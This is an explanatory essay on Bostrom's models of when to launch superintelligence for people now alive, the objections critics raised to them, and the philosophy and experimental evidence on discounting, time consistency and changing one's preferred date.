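Despite this apparently strong argument for speed, Bostrom concluded that on the impersonal view even a very long delay can be worthwhile if it lowers existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses most of its potential. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay we could realistically cause would last years or decades. If the future will last a billion years, raising the chance of reaching it by one percentage point is worth as much as 10 million years of it. Bostrom therefore estimated that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would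 justify a delay of more than 10 million years.

Safety can matter more even in a shorter future. In the earlier thousand-year example, an order with an even chance of working had an expected value of 5,000 units if it started at once. Waiting 20 years is better if it raises the chance of success by more than about 0.6 percentage points.

The best date is less clear for someone who counts only people alive now. In 2003, extinction would have taken about 40 years of life from each of roughly six billion people, a disaster that Bostrom thought comparable to poverty or disease. But he thought some of those people might live long enough to enjoy a far better future. They could miss it by dying in a catastrophe or of old age first, so on this view the agent has to balance speed against safety.

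The case for safety also has opponents. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* identifies the 2003 essay as the source of the belief that AI, because it could end humanity, needs a different kind of analysis from housing policy, medicine or even war.

### Forty years or 1,400

In his 2026 paper, Bostrom works out the balance for people who exist now. He sets aside "arcane" considerations, such as infinite ethics, aliens and the possibility that we live in a simulation. He also treats the launch of superintelligence as a single event, although the real process might be gradual. In a note to the forum version, he says he had also meant to analyse the impersonal view, but left it for future work that "might never get done".

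In his simplest model, the agent must launch superintelligence now or never. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left, based on a world life expectancy of 73 and a median age of a little over 30. If the launch succeeds, medicine keeps everyone's risk of dying at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent a year, so people live for another 1,400 years on average. If the launch fails, everyone dies immediately.

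A launch with a failure risk of x therefore gives each person an expected (1 − x) × 1,400 years. This is more than 40 years if the risk is below about 97 per cent.

The threshold is so high because people would gain so much from a successful launch. If a successful launch gave people 60 years instead of 1,400, they would gain on average only if the risk was below 33 per cent. If those 60 years were also twice as good as years are now, the threshold would be 67 per cent.

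The model also assumes that nothing worse than death can happen. Several forum readers objected that a badly designed AI, or the people who controlled it, might keep others alive in misery. If failure meant 1,400 years of misery, each as bad as a year after success would be good, the threshold would fall from 97 to 49 per cent.

### How long to wait for a safer launch

Few agents face a choice between now and never. In Bostrom's next model, the agent can wait while safety research lowers the risk by a constant percentage each year, but people keep dying in the meantime. If the launch happens in year t, the average person can expect this many more years of life:

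E(t) = (1 − e^(−m0·t)) / m0 + e^(−m0·t) × (1 − p0·e^(−r·t)) / m1

- m0 is the mortality hazard before the launch, the yearly rate at which people die. An average of 40 remaining years makes it 1/40, or 0.025.
- m1 is the mortality hazard after a successful launch, 1/1,400, or about 0.0007.
- p0 is the risk of failure if the launch happens today.
- r is the rate at which research lowers that risk. If research removes a fraction g of the remaining risk each year, r is −ln(1 − g), where ln is the natural logarithm. For 10 per cent a year, r is about 0.105.

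The first part of the formula is the time a person can expect to live before the launch. The second part multiplies the chance of living until the launch by the chance that it succeeds, then by the 1,400 years that follow.

The best date is the one that makes E(t) as large as possible:

t* = (1/r) × ln[p0(m0 + r) / (m0 − m1)]

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the agent should launch at once.

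Suppose the risk today is 50 per cent and research removes 10 per cent of it each year. Then p0(m0 + r) is about 0.065 and m0 − m1 is about 0.024. Dividing the first by the second gives 2.68, whose natural logarithm is 0.99. Dividing that by 0.105 gives a wait of about 9.4 years.

| Launch | Chance of living until then | Risk of failure | Expected years left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 100% | 50% | 700 |
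| Year 5 | 88% | 30% | 875 |
| Year 9.4 | 79% | 19% | 910 |
| Year 20 | 61% | 6% | 813 |
| Year 40 | 37% | 1% | 537 |

Around the best date, another year of research lowers the risk by about 2 percentage points. But 2.5 per cent of people die during that year, and each of them had an 81 per cent chance of a very long life. That loss is also about 2 percentage points, so waiting longer brings no net gain.

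The wait is longest when research reduces the risk at a moderate rate. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by only 1 per cent a year, the agent should launch at once, because the deaths during the wait would outweigh the gains from research. If the risk falls by half each year, the agent should wait 3.9 years, by which time the launch is fairly safe. If it falls by 99 per cent a year, the agent should wait just under a year.

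Slow progress can justify a long wait if the launch would otherwise almost certainly fail. With a 99 per cent risk that falls by 0.1 per cent a year, the best wait is 58 years. (One of the published results looks like a mistake: for a 95 per cent risk that falls by 1 per cent a year, Bostrom gives 14.3 years, but his formula gives 31.4.)

#### Different people, different dates

Old and sick people have more reason than others to want an early launch. If the risk again starts at 50 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, then by Bostrom's formula the best wait for people with 10 years left on average is about four months, when the risk is still 48 per cent. For people with 80 years left, the best wait is 15.3 years, when the risk has fallen to 10 per cent.

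The two groups could agree on every fact about the launch and still prefer dates 15 years apart. The 9.4-year figure is a compromise based on average life expectancy and isn't the best date for either group.

#### Asking again a year later

If the agent plans to wait 9.4 years and uses the formula again after one year, the remaining wait is 8.4 years. The risk has fallen from 50 to 45 per cent, and the survivors still have 40 years left on average, because the model keeps the death rate constant. After five years, the risk is about 30 per cent and the remaining wait is 4.4 years. The agent therefore has no reason to change its plan.

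The agent is waiting for research to lower the risk from 50 per cent to about 19 per cent. A forum reader worried that if people still had 40 years left each time the agent asked, the model might recommend the same wait every year and the launch would never come. That would be true if the risk stayed at 50 per cent, but each year of research brings it closer to 19 per cent.

### Discounting, better lives and caution

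Discounting favoured an early start when only the date changed, but in this model it can favour a later one, because most of the benefit of a successful launch lies centuries away. At a discount rate of 3 per cent, an average of 1,400 more years counts for only about 33 years, while 40 more years counts for about 18. A successful launch is then less than twice as good as never launching, instead of 35 times as good, so people should be less willing to risk their lives for it. The best wait in the main example rises from 9.4 to 11.3 years.

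Discounting instead brings the launch forward if life afterwards is also sufficiently better, because an impatient person doesn't want to put off the better years. When each year after the launch is worth twice as much as a year before it, the best wait is 9.2 years without discounting and 6.7 years with a 3 per cent discount rate. If research removes 10 per cent of the risk each year, discounting shortens the best wait whenever life after the launch is at least about a quarter better.

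Improving the order further has a limited effect on the best date. A better order makes the agent want to reach it sooner, but it also makes the agent want the launch to succeed more, so it has a reason to wait. In the main example, an agent with a 3 per cent discount rate would wait about 3.6 years even if life after the launch were infinitely good.

So far, 1,400 years have counted for 35 times as much as 40. A person who values years this way would be indifferent to a coin toss that either doubled her remaining life or killed her. Bostrom thinks few people would accept such a bet. Based on studies in health economics, he assumes that the value of a life is proportional to its length raised to the power of 0.74. Doubling a life then makes it only about 1.67 times as valuable, which isn't enough to justify the coin toss.

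This makes people more cautious. In the example with a 3 per cent discount rate and life twice as good after the launch, the best wait rises from 6.7 to 8.4 years, and the risk at launch falls from about 25 to 21 per cent. The table shows how each change affects the best wait if research removes 10 per cent of the risk each year.

| Assumptions | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 80% risk today |
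|---|---|---|---|
| No discounting | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 3 per cent discount rate | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| As above, with life twice as good after launch | Launch now | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| As above, with caution about long lives | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

The size of today's risk affects the best date much more than any of these adjustments. This makes the model hard to use, because people disagree widely about that risk and there is no established figure for it.

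### Why the best pause may come late

Safety research probably won't progress at a constant rate. Until a system powerful enough to launch exists, researchers have to study weaker ones and guess which of their methods will still work. Once it exists, they can test it under controlled conditions and use its abilities to speed up their research. Bostrom expects rapid progress then, followed by a slowdown as researchers run out of easier problems.

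In one of his scenarios, the system is five years away, and research lowers the risk by 5 per cent a year until then. Once the system exists, the risk falls at a rate of 70 per cent a year for the first 0.3 years, then 25 per cent for a year, 5 per cent for five years, and 2 per cent a year after that. The first 1.3 years of the pause therefore remove almost half of the remaining risk, while the next five years remove less than a quarter of what is left.

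With a 50 per cent risk today, the best pause in this scenario lasts 1.3 years, ending just as progress slows. With a 20 per cent risk it lasts about nine months, and with a 95 per cent risk it lasts five years. These results include a 3 per cent discount rate, a better life after the launch and caution about long lives.

If the agent could also choose how quickly the system arrived, it would try to get it sooner. With a 50 per cent risk today, it would skip the first five years and still pause for 1.3 years, launching 3.7 years earlier than with neither the speed-up nor the pause. Bostrom sums up this strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The same number of people die during a year of waiting whether it comes before or after the system exists, but a year of waiting afterwards improves safety more.

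This advice depends heavily on the burst of progress that Bostrom assumes. If access to the real system helped researchers less than he expects, they would have less reason to hurry to build it. A developer that rushed might also have too little time or money left to pause.

The best pause also depends on the death rate. If medicine cut that rate to one in 1,400 a year just as the system became available, the best pause with a 50 per cent risk today would rise from 1.3 to 6.3 years. If the death rate doubled instead, perhaps because weaker AI systems had made war or biological attacks more likely, the best pause with a 95 per cent risk today would fall from 5 years to 1.3.

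Bostrom lists many ways a real pause could go wrong. It could, for example, move research to less careful countries or into military programmes. Computer hardware could keep improving in the meantime, so that AI advanced dangerously fast once the pause ended. The pause could even become permanent. Bostrom thinks a leading developer could avoid many of these problems by using its lead over competitors to take extra precautions, because that kind of pause ends when someone catches up. But he wrote early in 2026 that any such lead was only a few months, less than the 1.3 years in the example.

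### A policy instead of a date

In the models so far, the agent knows the risk and how quickly it will fall. In practice it would probably have to test the system and revise its estimate. Bostrom models this with an agent that initially considers seven levels of starting risk, from 1 to 99 per cent, equally likely. The agent tests the system each time research has lowered the true risk by another 20 per cent. A system with a 30 per cent risk has a 30 per cent chance of failing the test.

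If the agent begins with these seven levels and starts testing immediately, its average estimate of the risk is 50 per cent at first and 40 per cent by the time of the first test. The estimate then falls to about 24 per cent if the system passes, or rises to about 64 per cent if it fails. One test can't reliably distinguish a 10 per cent risk from a 20 per cent risk, but several failures in a row are strong evidence that the system is dangerous.

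An agent that responds to these results can't name the best launch date in advance, so it can only choose a policy for when to launch and when to keep working, depending on the evidence. In the scenario where the system is five years away, the agent would pause for an average of 1.1 years if the initial risk was really 1 per cent and 5.5 years if it was really 99 per cent. Without tests, it would pause for 1.3 years in both cases.

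Tests can make the average wait longer or shorter. In the same scenario, they lengthen it from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lower the average risk at launch from 20 to 17 per cent. In another scenario, where the system already exists, they shorten the average wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raise the risk from about 15 to 17 per cent. The agent does better with tests in both scenarios, but by no more than 4 per cent on Bostrom's measure of value. He attributes the small gains partly to his assumption that the tests are infrequent and not very sensitive.

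Whether an agent commits to a date or a policy affects what counts as keeping to its plan. If it promised to launch in year 9 and waited until year 12, it broke its promise. But if it promised to launch once the evidence was good enough, and the system failed a test in year 9, waiting keeps the promise. This policy works only if the people in charge respond to the results. If they would launch even after a failed test, the test has no option value.

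### Would anyone accept a 97 per cent risk?

One forum reader argued that the simplest model cannot guide action. Suppose we could give 3 per cent of humanity another 1,400 years by killing the other 97 per cent today. If we chose the survivors at random, each person would have the same life expectancy as under a launch with a 97 per cent risk of killing everyone. Most people would find the killing horrifying. The launch seems even worse to anyone who cares about later generations, because the survivors of the killing could have children and rebuild.

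Bostrom replied that the model shows only that, under its assumptions, a launch raises life expectancy at risks of up to 97 per cent, not that such a risk is acceptable. The model leaves out how the benefits are distributed and people's reluctance to bet their lives on a very long future, which is why he then built more complicated models. He also thought there might be a moral difference between killing people in a lottery and allowing technology to advance. The lottery would also leave some people dead and others with very long lives, which matters to those who care about equal outcomes as well as equal chances.

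This answers the charge that he recommends a 97 per cent risk, but the reader pointed out that launching can also be optimal despite a large risk in the later models. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and research removes 5 per cent of the remaining risk each year, the best launch date in the basic timing model is after about nine years, with a 32 per cent risk remaining and an expected life of 774 years. By the reader's comparison, that is like killing almost a third of humanity to give everyone else a long life.

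The comparison is imperfect because everyone who faces the launch might also benefit from it, while the lottery's organisers deliberately kill people. But the people facing the launch haven't chosen to accept the risk, so the difference is smaller than it first seems.

### People and preferences outside the model

Most of the other objections concern the people the model doesn't count. In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom finds it surprising that Bostrom focuses on people alive today, since his earlier work helped to found longtermism, the view that the far future matters enormously. Haggstrom calls Bostrom's statement of this limit a "deniability clause" because, he argues, policymakers may take the paper as advice to hurry, while Bostrom can say he was only working out what one moral view implies. Haggstrom thinks Bostrom is responsible for choosing to publish this analysis first and leaving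 the one that counts future people for a future that might never come.

In the forum discussion, Bostrom said that he doesn't think the person-affecting view is right all things considered. He thinks it may be part of a more complicated view, and that it can be useful to examine one part at a time. This is a normal way to do philosophy, and the paper's abstract states the restriction. But critics pointed out that the conclusion calls surgery the appropriate analogy for developing superintelligence without repeating that this depends on whom we count. The paper does say that its analysis alone doesn't support any particular policy.

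The restriction makes a big difference to the date. Suppose, as one reader proposed, that people would give up 10 per cent of their life expectancy to protect later generations. In the main example, they could then wait about 19.6 years instead of 9.4, and the risk at launch would fall from 19 to 6 per cent. Expected life changes slowly around the best date, so living people can make others much safer while giving up fairly little of their own life expectancy.

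On the impersonal view, the wait could be longer still. Bostrom cites an earlier model that compares the risk of the launch with the risk that humanity dies out while waiting for it. Suppose the risk of dying out is 0.1 per cent a year and a successful launch would end it. If the launch's risk of failure again starts at 50 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, humanity's chance of survival is highest with a wait of about 38 years, when the risk of failure has fallen below 1 per cent. Individual deaths don't shorten this wait, because other people take the place of those who die.

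#### What do living people want?

Even a model that counts only living people could include their concern for others, since many want their children to be happy or don't want humanity to end. Haggstrom thinks that if you asked an ordinary person what risk of an AI catastrophe she would accept for the chance to live to 1,000, she would probably find the question absurd, and certainly wouldn't answer 95 per cent, or even 1 per cent. He allows that people may be confused about what they really want, but thinks acting on that assumption would be extremely paternalistic.

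Bostrom discusses concern for other living people. A grandmother might want a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, while they might want an earlier one for hers, and he suspects such preferences roughly cancel out. This argument doesn't cover concern for people who don't exist yet. He told a critic that the wish for humanity to survive would need a separate analysis.

He also argued that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on distant generations, so the person-affecting view describes them better than a view that weighs all possible people equally. The critic agreed that governments don't give everyone equal weight, but said this differs greatly from not caring whether humanity dies out. That seems right, since a government can neglect distant generations and still consider human extinction a catastrophe.

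One reader disagreed with giving the future more weight, arguing that we should usually help the billions of people who are alive now or soon will be, rather than let speculation about the next few million years outweigh them.

#### Are there other ways to live longer?

Some critics accepted the goal of saving living people but doubted that this required superintelligence. Better medicine might slow ageing, or cryonics might preserve people's brains until someone could revive them. The paper shows what would happen if death rates fell, but it doesn't estimate how likely that is without superintelligence. Bostrom agreed in the discussion that either method could justify a later launch. He noted that progress in longevity medicine had been slow, and that hardly anyone signs up for cryonics, even though existing technology might be good enough.

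Replacing the 1,400 years with a much larger number would hardly change the best launch date. Even if people lived forever after a successful launch, the best wait in the main example would fall only from 9.4 to 9.1 years, because the model already makes life after the launch so much longer than life before it. This answers a related complaint that the 1,400 years seem arbitrary, and that a much larger number would make the model recommend launching immediately in most cases.

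#### Who should agree to the risk?

Haggstrom also criticises Bostrom for saying nothing about consent. Haggstrom admits that requiring everyone on Earth to agree may be too much, since it would amount to banning superintelligence. But he thinks a solid majority of the world's population should give informed consent before anyone launches it.

A vote would let people express the preferences that the model leaves out, but it wouldn't make the date fair to everyone, because people with 10 years left to live and people with 80 would have good reason to vote differently. Those who lost would have to accept either a launch they thought too dangerous or a delay they didn't expect to survive.

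## Why might the preferred date change when the question is asked again?

Bostrom's agent chose to wait 9.4 years before launching, and a year later it still preferred the same date. Other agents would change their preferred date simply because it had come closer, without having learned anything new. Whether an agent does this depends on how it weighs later goods against sooner ones.

In another invented example, an agent can choose a modest order worth 100 units or wait ten years longer for a better one worth 150. For simplicity, an order's whole value counts on the day it starts. The agent faces three versions of this choice.

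| Name | Choice time | Options |
|---|---|---|
| Near choice | Year 0 | 100 in year 0, or 150 in year 10 |
| Distant choice | Year 0 | 100 in year 30, or 150 in year 40 |
| Repeated choice | Year 30 | 100 in year 30, or 150 in year 40 |

Stationarity requires the same answer to the near choice and the distant choice, because delaying both orders by 30 years shouldn't change their ranking. Time invariance requires the same answer to the near choice and the repeated choice, which both offer 100 at once or 150 in ten years and differ only in calendar date. Time consistency requires the same answer to the distant choice and the repeated choice, which offer the same two orders on the same two dates.

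Halevy (2015) proves in *Time Consistency* that any two of these properties imply the third. The table shows why, since two answers that both match the answer to the near choice must also match each other. His general proof starts with two dated options that an agent ranks equally in year 0. By time invariance, the agent would also rank them equally in year 30 if both came 30 years later. By stationarity, it would still rank them equally in year 30 if both were moved back to their original dates. The agent therefore ranks the original options equally in both years, as time consistency requires. The proofs for the other two pairs of properties work the same way.

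None of the properties requires patience. An agent that discounts value at 5 per cent a year, compounded continuously, treats 150 units in ten years as worth 91 now, so it takes the 100 in all three choices. At 3 per cent, the 150 is worth 111, and the agent waits for it every time. Both agents satisfy all three properties. An agent could want the earliest start on offer every time it was asked and still have consistent preferences.

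Schwarz points out in *Time consistency and stationarity* that time invariance requires more than unchanging tastes. His example is someone who enjoys an occasional glass of wine. She wants one today because she had none yesterday, but she doesn't want one in ten days, because she will have had one the day before. When that day comes she still won't want it, so she is time consistent. But she violates both stationarity and time invariance, although her tastes haven't changed. Similarly, an agent might be happy to start a new order today but not in year 30, if it knows that people will be recovering from another upheaval then.

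### Why a constant rate keeps the plan

According to the HET Website's *Varying Time Preference*, Ramsey saw in 1928 that someone who discounts his own future must use one constant rate, or he will later change his plans. Strotz (1955) gave the full argument in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*. He imagined a person who plans how to use up a fixed stock of goods over time, can revise the plan whenever he likes, and meets no surprises along the way.

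Strotz separated two reasons for giving a future pleasure more or less weight. He might look forward to champagne on 26 September because it is his birthday, and that reason is the same in January as in August. Or he might care more about the champagne as the day gets nearer. Only the second reason can lead him to change his plan, because the weight it gives the champagne changes as time passes.

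In 1956, the years 1957 and 1958 are one and two years away. In 1957, they are zero and one year away. A plan made in 1956 for dividing goods between them will still be preferred in 1957 only if their relative weight stays the same. The weight must therefore fall by the same proportion from one year's delay to two as from no delay to one. The same reasoning applies to every later pair of years. If each extra year multiplies the weight by k, a good d years away has a weight of k^d. This is exponential discounting, or discounting at a constant rate. If k is 1, there is no discounting.

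Strotz called this the "harmony case". In this case, the goods themselves can still change with the calendar date, as when an order improves each year or safety research lowers the risk of a launch. Bostrom's agent keeps its date partly because a constant death rate affects the sums in the same way as a constant discount rate.

Ben, in Greaves's example, also discounts the future at a constant rate, so he changes his mind about the doughnuts only on Wednesday, when he can no longer act on the change.

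Koopmans included stationarity among his conditions for ranking endless futures. *Collective Intertemporal Choice* (Millner and Heal, 2016) reports that he said these conditions concerned only the ranking that guides present decisions and didn't imply that the same ranking would apply a year later. An agent can therefore discount at a constant rate today and still change its mind if it uses a different constant rate when it chooses again.

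### A better order loses its appeal

Psychologists often use a different pattern, hyperbolic discounting, in which the discount rate is high for short delays and low for long ones. *Four days later in Cincinnati* (Read, Frederick and Airoldi, 2012) credits the most familiar formula to James Mazur, who in 1987 divided the value of a good by 1 + kt, where t is the delay and k measures impatience. If k is 0.1 a year, the discount rate is 10 per cent a year for an immediate good and 2.5 per cent for one 30 years away.

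An agent with these weights changes its mind about the two orders.

| Choice time | 100 in year 30 | 150 in year 40 | Preferred start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 0 | 25 | 30 | Year 40 |
| Year 10 | 33 | 38 | Year 40 |
| Year 20 | 50 | 50 | Either |
| Year 30 | 100 | 75 | Year 30 |

In year 0, the extra ten years lower the weight from a quarter to a fifth, and the later order easily makes up for that by being 50% better. In year 30, the same ten years lower the weight from 1 to a half, and being 50% better is no longer enough. The agent's preference switches to the earlier order in year 20, although neither order has changed and the agent has learned nothing.

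Hyperbolic discounting changes the preferred date only if the better order is worth between 125 and 200 units. If it were worth more, the agent would wait for it even in year 30, and if it were worth less, the agent would never have planned to wait.

This agent satisfies time invariance because it always prefers 100 immediately to 150 in ten years. It violates the other two properties. Two more agents each satisfy a different one of those two.

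| How the agent discounts | Near choice | Distant choice | Repeated choice | Property it satisfies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic, counting from the choice time | 100 | 150 | 100 | Time invariance |
| Hyperbolic, always counting from year 0 | 100 | 150 | 150 | Time consistency |
| 3 per cent in year 0, 5 per cent in year 30 | 150 | 150 | 100 | Stationarity |

The agent that always counts from year 0 keeps its plan even if its discount rate isn't constant, because in year 30 it still compares 25 with 30. This is consistent with Strotz, whose result covers weights that depend on the distance from the present. But the agent has to treat year 0 as special forever, and someone who first faced the choice in year 30 would have no obvious reason to do that.

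### The start that never arrives

The second reversal can occur with only one order. Starting it causes an immediate loss of 70 units, perhaps because people have to rebuild their institutions, and brings a gain of 100 units five years later. The agent has the same hyperbolic weights as before, and the numbers are again invented.

| Years until the start | Benefit, weighted | Cost, weighted | Net value |
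|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66.7 | 70.0 | −3.3 |
| 5 | 50.0 | 46.7 | +3.3 |
| 15.6 | 32.7 | 27.3 | +5.3 |
| 30 | 22.2 | 17.5 | +4.7 |
| 60 | 13.3 | 10.0 | +3.3 |

Any start more than about 1.7 years away looks worthwhile, but a start today doesn't. Whenever the agent chooses, the best date is about 15.6 years ahead. At year 0 it plans to start at about year 15.6, but a year later it prefers year 16.6, and so on forever. Each postponement looks trivial, and the first gains less than 0.01 units.

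Strotz saw this pattern in ordinary life, as when people plan to save more from next month or to give up smoking after the weekend. He called the endless postponement of unpleasant tasks the "mañana effect". The United States Army seems to have understood it too, since it let volunteers begin with a furlough, which attracted people who wanted the security of army life but didn't want to start right away.

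The owner of the EverBetter Wine never drank it either, but she always ranked later dates above earlier ones because her wine kept improving. This agent's ranking changes over time. In year 0 it ranks year 16 above year 40 as a time to start, but by year 16 it no longer does.

With exponential discounting, the preferred date can't change. The net value of a start d years away is k^d × (100k^5 − 70), and the part in brackets doesn't depend on d. If it is positive, a delay shrinks the gain, so the agent should start now. If it is negative, a delay shrinks the loss, so the agent should never start.

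Starting today breaks even at a discount rate of about 7.1 per cent a year. At 3 per cent it gains about 16 units, and at 10 per cent it loses about 9. An agent that doesn't discount at all gains 30 units whenever it starts, so it has no reason to prefer one date over another.

#### Binding oneself or planning around the change

According to Strotz, an agent that foresees its own reversal has two options. It can precommit by making the later change impossible or expensive, or it can follow what he called "consistent planning" and choose the best plan among those it will actually carry out. Whether the reversal is a mistake is a separate question.

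In the example with two orders, an agent that can bind itself in year 0 will choose the better order, which it values at 30. One that can't will start the modest order in year 30, which it values at only 25. Binding matters more in the example with an immediate cost. There, a clear-sighted agent knows that it will never start unless it binds itself, which it can do by fixing a date 15.6 years ahead, for an expected 5.3 units. A law that took effect in two years would still be worth passing, but only by about half a unit.

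Strotz showed that his consistent planner behaves as if he discounted everything at the constant rate he applies to the immediate future. For our agent that rate is 10 per cent, so it would choose the modest order in the first example and never start in the second. Strotz's rule therefore gives the same answers as the direct reasoning in both examples.

People sometimes give up money to bind themselves. Strotz took his university salary in twelve instalments instead of nine, although he could have earned interest by taking it sooner. He thought people would precommit more often if they were less uncertain about their future tastes and opportunities. An agent choosing a world order has the same problem on a larger scale, because binding itself to year 40 gives up the option value of anything it might learn before then.

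### Do people satisfy the three properties?

Most experiments use small sums of money and delays of a few weeks, so they are weak evidence about how anyone would choose a world order. They are more useful for showing how easy it is to mistake one property for another.

Many researchers ask people about near and distant rewards in a single sitting. In one study by Gideon Keren and Peter Roelofsma, 82 per cent of people preferred a smaller reward immediately to a larger one four weeks later. When both rewards were delayed by a further 26 weeks, only 37 per cent preferred the smaller one. This violates stationarity, but it doesn't show that the people who chose to wait would change their minds after 26 weeks.

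Read and colleagues explain that people who prefer a smaller payment now, but a larger, later one when both are distant, won't necessarily change their minds as time passes. A teenager whose girlfriend has a birthday in three weeks may prefer $100 now to $110 in four weeks because he needs the money for a present. He may also prefer $110 in 30 weeks to $100 in 26, since both payments come after the birthday. He has no reason to change either answer later. Doubt about whether the money will arrive can have the same effect. Cash today is safer than a post-dated cheque, but two post-dated cheques may be about equally risky.

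Researchers have to ask people again to find out whether they change their plans. Halevy did this with first-year economics students in Vancouver. The students first showed how much more than $100 they would need to wait an extra week, both when the $100 was available at once (the near choice) and when it was available in four weeks (the distant choice). Four weeks later, they chose again between $100 at once and a larger sum the week after (the repeated choice). Of the 117 students in the main analysis, 48 per cent were time consistent.

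| Properties that the answers satisfied | Students | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 41 | 35% |
| Time consistency only | 15 | 13% |
| Stationarity only | 25 | 21% |
| Time invariance only | 12 | 10% |
| None | 24 | 21% |

People with purely hyperbolic preferences would satisfy only time invariance. Just 12 students fit that description, and only three of them were more impatient about immediate money than about later money. A test in a single sitting would have missed the 25 students who gave the same answer to both early questions and then changed their minds. It would also have wrongly classified as inconsistent the 15 who kept to their plans but whose choices were not stationary.

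The share who were time consistent rises to 60 per cent if we ignore differences of a dollar. In a second experiment with 59 students, it was 42 per cent if we count those differences and 56 per cent if we ignore them.

In *Be patient when measuring hyperbolic discounting*, Janssens, Kramer and Swart found a similar mismatch among 240 people from farming households in Nigeria. Participants divided ten vouchers between an earlier and a later payment, and each voucher was worth at least as much if they waited. Two months later they could change the split. About 43 per cent violated time consistency, but only 24 per cent violated both time consistency and stationarity, as a hyperbolic discounter would.

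Those who violated only time consistency had less access to informal credit and had lost more wealth in the meantime. Many of them may have run short of cash. *Identifying Time Preference Shocks* also reports survey evidence, from before an Italian earthquake, that people's stated time preferences respond to changes in their income. A poor harvest is new information, so someone who changes her plan because of it isn't necessarily time inconsistent.

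People do not always become more impatient as a reward approaches. Read and colleagues asked 128 people to choose between options such as £21 on one date and £22 a week later, then asked again as the payments came closer. Of 86 changes of mind, 44 were towards the smaller, sooner sum and 42 towards the larger, later one. In a second experiment, with 201 Americans and online gift certificates, 19 changes were towards the sooner option and 20 towards the later one. One woman said she had changed her mind because she remembered her husband's birthday.

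Earlier studies had found changes in opposite directions. Among patients in a programme for drug and alcohol problems, 26 of 30 changes were towards the sooner money, but among business students 66 of 95 were towards the later money. The most one-sided result came when people chose between fruit and junk food a week ahead and again on the day. Of the 75 who switched, 70 ended up with junk food.

Read and colleagues suspect that seeing and smelling food causes such reversals more than being able to eat it soon. If they are right, we can learn little about institutions from the snack study. People may still put off a new order when its drawbacks become vivid, but a discount formula would not be the best explanation for the delay.

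### Governments with a fixed schedule

Public bodies often write down their discount rates, so we can check them directly. In *Separating Discounting from Changing Utility*, Webb (2026) compares the rates that two countries use to appraise public projects. The United States uses a constant 2 per cent a year, while Britain uses 3.5 per cent for delays of up to 30 years, 3 per cent for 31 to 75 years and 2.5 per cent after that. Officials with quite different values will apply the same schedule over the years, and Webb asks what principle could justify that.

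Webb's answer relies on comparing periods of time. Two periods carry equal weight for an official if she doesn't care which one an improvement comes in. Using the same schedule at every choice time amounts to what Webb calls "time tradeoff invariance", which requires periods of equal weight to stay equal when both periods and the choice time move by the same amount. To get a constant rate, he adds "time tradeoff consistency", which requires them to stay equal when only the choice time moves. Given some basic conditions, such as a complete ranking of the options, both principles hold exactly when the discount rate is constant.

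Suppose an official can choose between ten good years beginning in year 30 and a longer run beginning in year 40, with every good year equally good. At the American rate, the later run has to last about 12.5 years to be as attractive as the earlier one, whether she chooses in year 0 or in year 30. At the British rates, applied year by year, it has to last about 14.3 years if she chooses in year 0 and 15.4 if she chooses in year 30. So if the later run lasts 15 years, a British official in year 0 would plan to wait for it, but her successor in year 30 would choose the earlier run.

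Webb's condition is more realistic than the standard model because it doesn't require officials to agree about what is good. But this means that officials who use the same constant discount rate may still prefer different dates. In the example where starting costs 70 units and brings 100 five years later, an official who discounts at 3 per cent would start at once. If her successor used the same rate but thought the order would bring only 80 units, he would expect to lose about 1 unit and would never start it.

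## Is it a mistake to change one's preferred date?

Whether an official makes a mistake by moving a planned start from year 40 to year 30 depends on why she changed her mind. If engineers report in year 25 that waiting will no longer improve the order, she has a good reason to start sooner. She could have included this condition in her original plan, just as an agent might plan to launch a system only after good test results.

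New options are harder to plan for, because nobody can list future inventions. *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations* (2026) draws on chess programs, which can't follow every line of play to the end and so give a rough score to the positions where they stop looking. An agent can likewise put a rough value on leaving room for inventions that it can't yet describe. If somebody later finds a way to start the better order in year 30, the agent can use it without contradicting its earlier views. But a new option shouldn't by itself change how the agent ranks the old ones. A diner who prefers steak to chicken would need some other reason to switch to chicken on hearing that there is also fish.

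The agent with hyperbolic weights has neither excuse when it gives up the better order in year 40 for the modest one in year 30.

The disputed case is when someone's preferred date changes because their values have. Podgorski (2025), in *Rationality and Time Bias*, mentions someone who cares most about a career when young but more about family after having a child. This person may not have discovered any new fact, yet most people wouldn't call the change irrational. Such a change is much like learning if the earlier self would have accepted it as a correction. But if the earlier self would have seen it as value drift, the two selves disagree, and we need some other reason to side with one of them.

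### Paying twice for the same date

The best-known argument against changing one's mind without learning anything is that other people can profit from it. Suppose the modest order is due to start in year 30 and a broker controls the schedule. In year 0, he offers to replace it with the better order in year 40 for a fee of 2 units. The agent values the modest order at 25 and the better one at 30, so it pays. In year 30, he offers to bring back the modest order for 10 units. The agent now values the modest order at 100 and the better one at 75, so it pays again. It ends up with its original order and start date, but has lost 12 units.

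This is worse than ordinary impatience. An impatient agent that takes a small good now instead of a large one later at least gets what it wants at the time. The agent here would have done better by its earlier standards and its later ones if it had refused both offers, as Podgorski points out about a similar case.

A foresighted agent would refuse the broker's first offer, because it would know that it was going to buy back the earlier date. It would, however, pay up to 5 units for a postponement that nobody could reverse. By refusing, the agent avoids the broker's fees, but it still ends up with the modest order instead of carrying out its plan.

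Some philosophers deny that the double payment is irrational. According to Isaac Levi and Brian Hedden, whose replies Podgorski discusses, two trades that are bad together count against an agent's rationality only if it controlled both at the same time. In year 0 our agent controls only the first trade. If it had controlled both then, it would have bought the postponement and refused to undo it.

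Pettigrew replies that no other set of preferences would serve the agent better, by its own standards, in every situation. An agent that didn't discount would be safe from the broker. But if that agent faced only a single choice, in year 30, it would wait for the better order, which our agent would by then consider a bad deal.

The argument also seems to prove too much. The person who came to care more about family might have paid for a training course at 25 and then paid to get out of a demanding contract at 35. If paying to do something and later paying to undo it were enough to show irrationality, hardly anyone could rationally have a change of heart.

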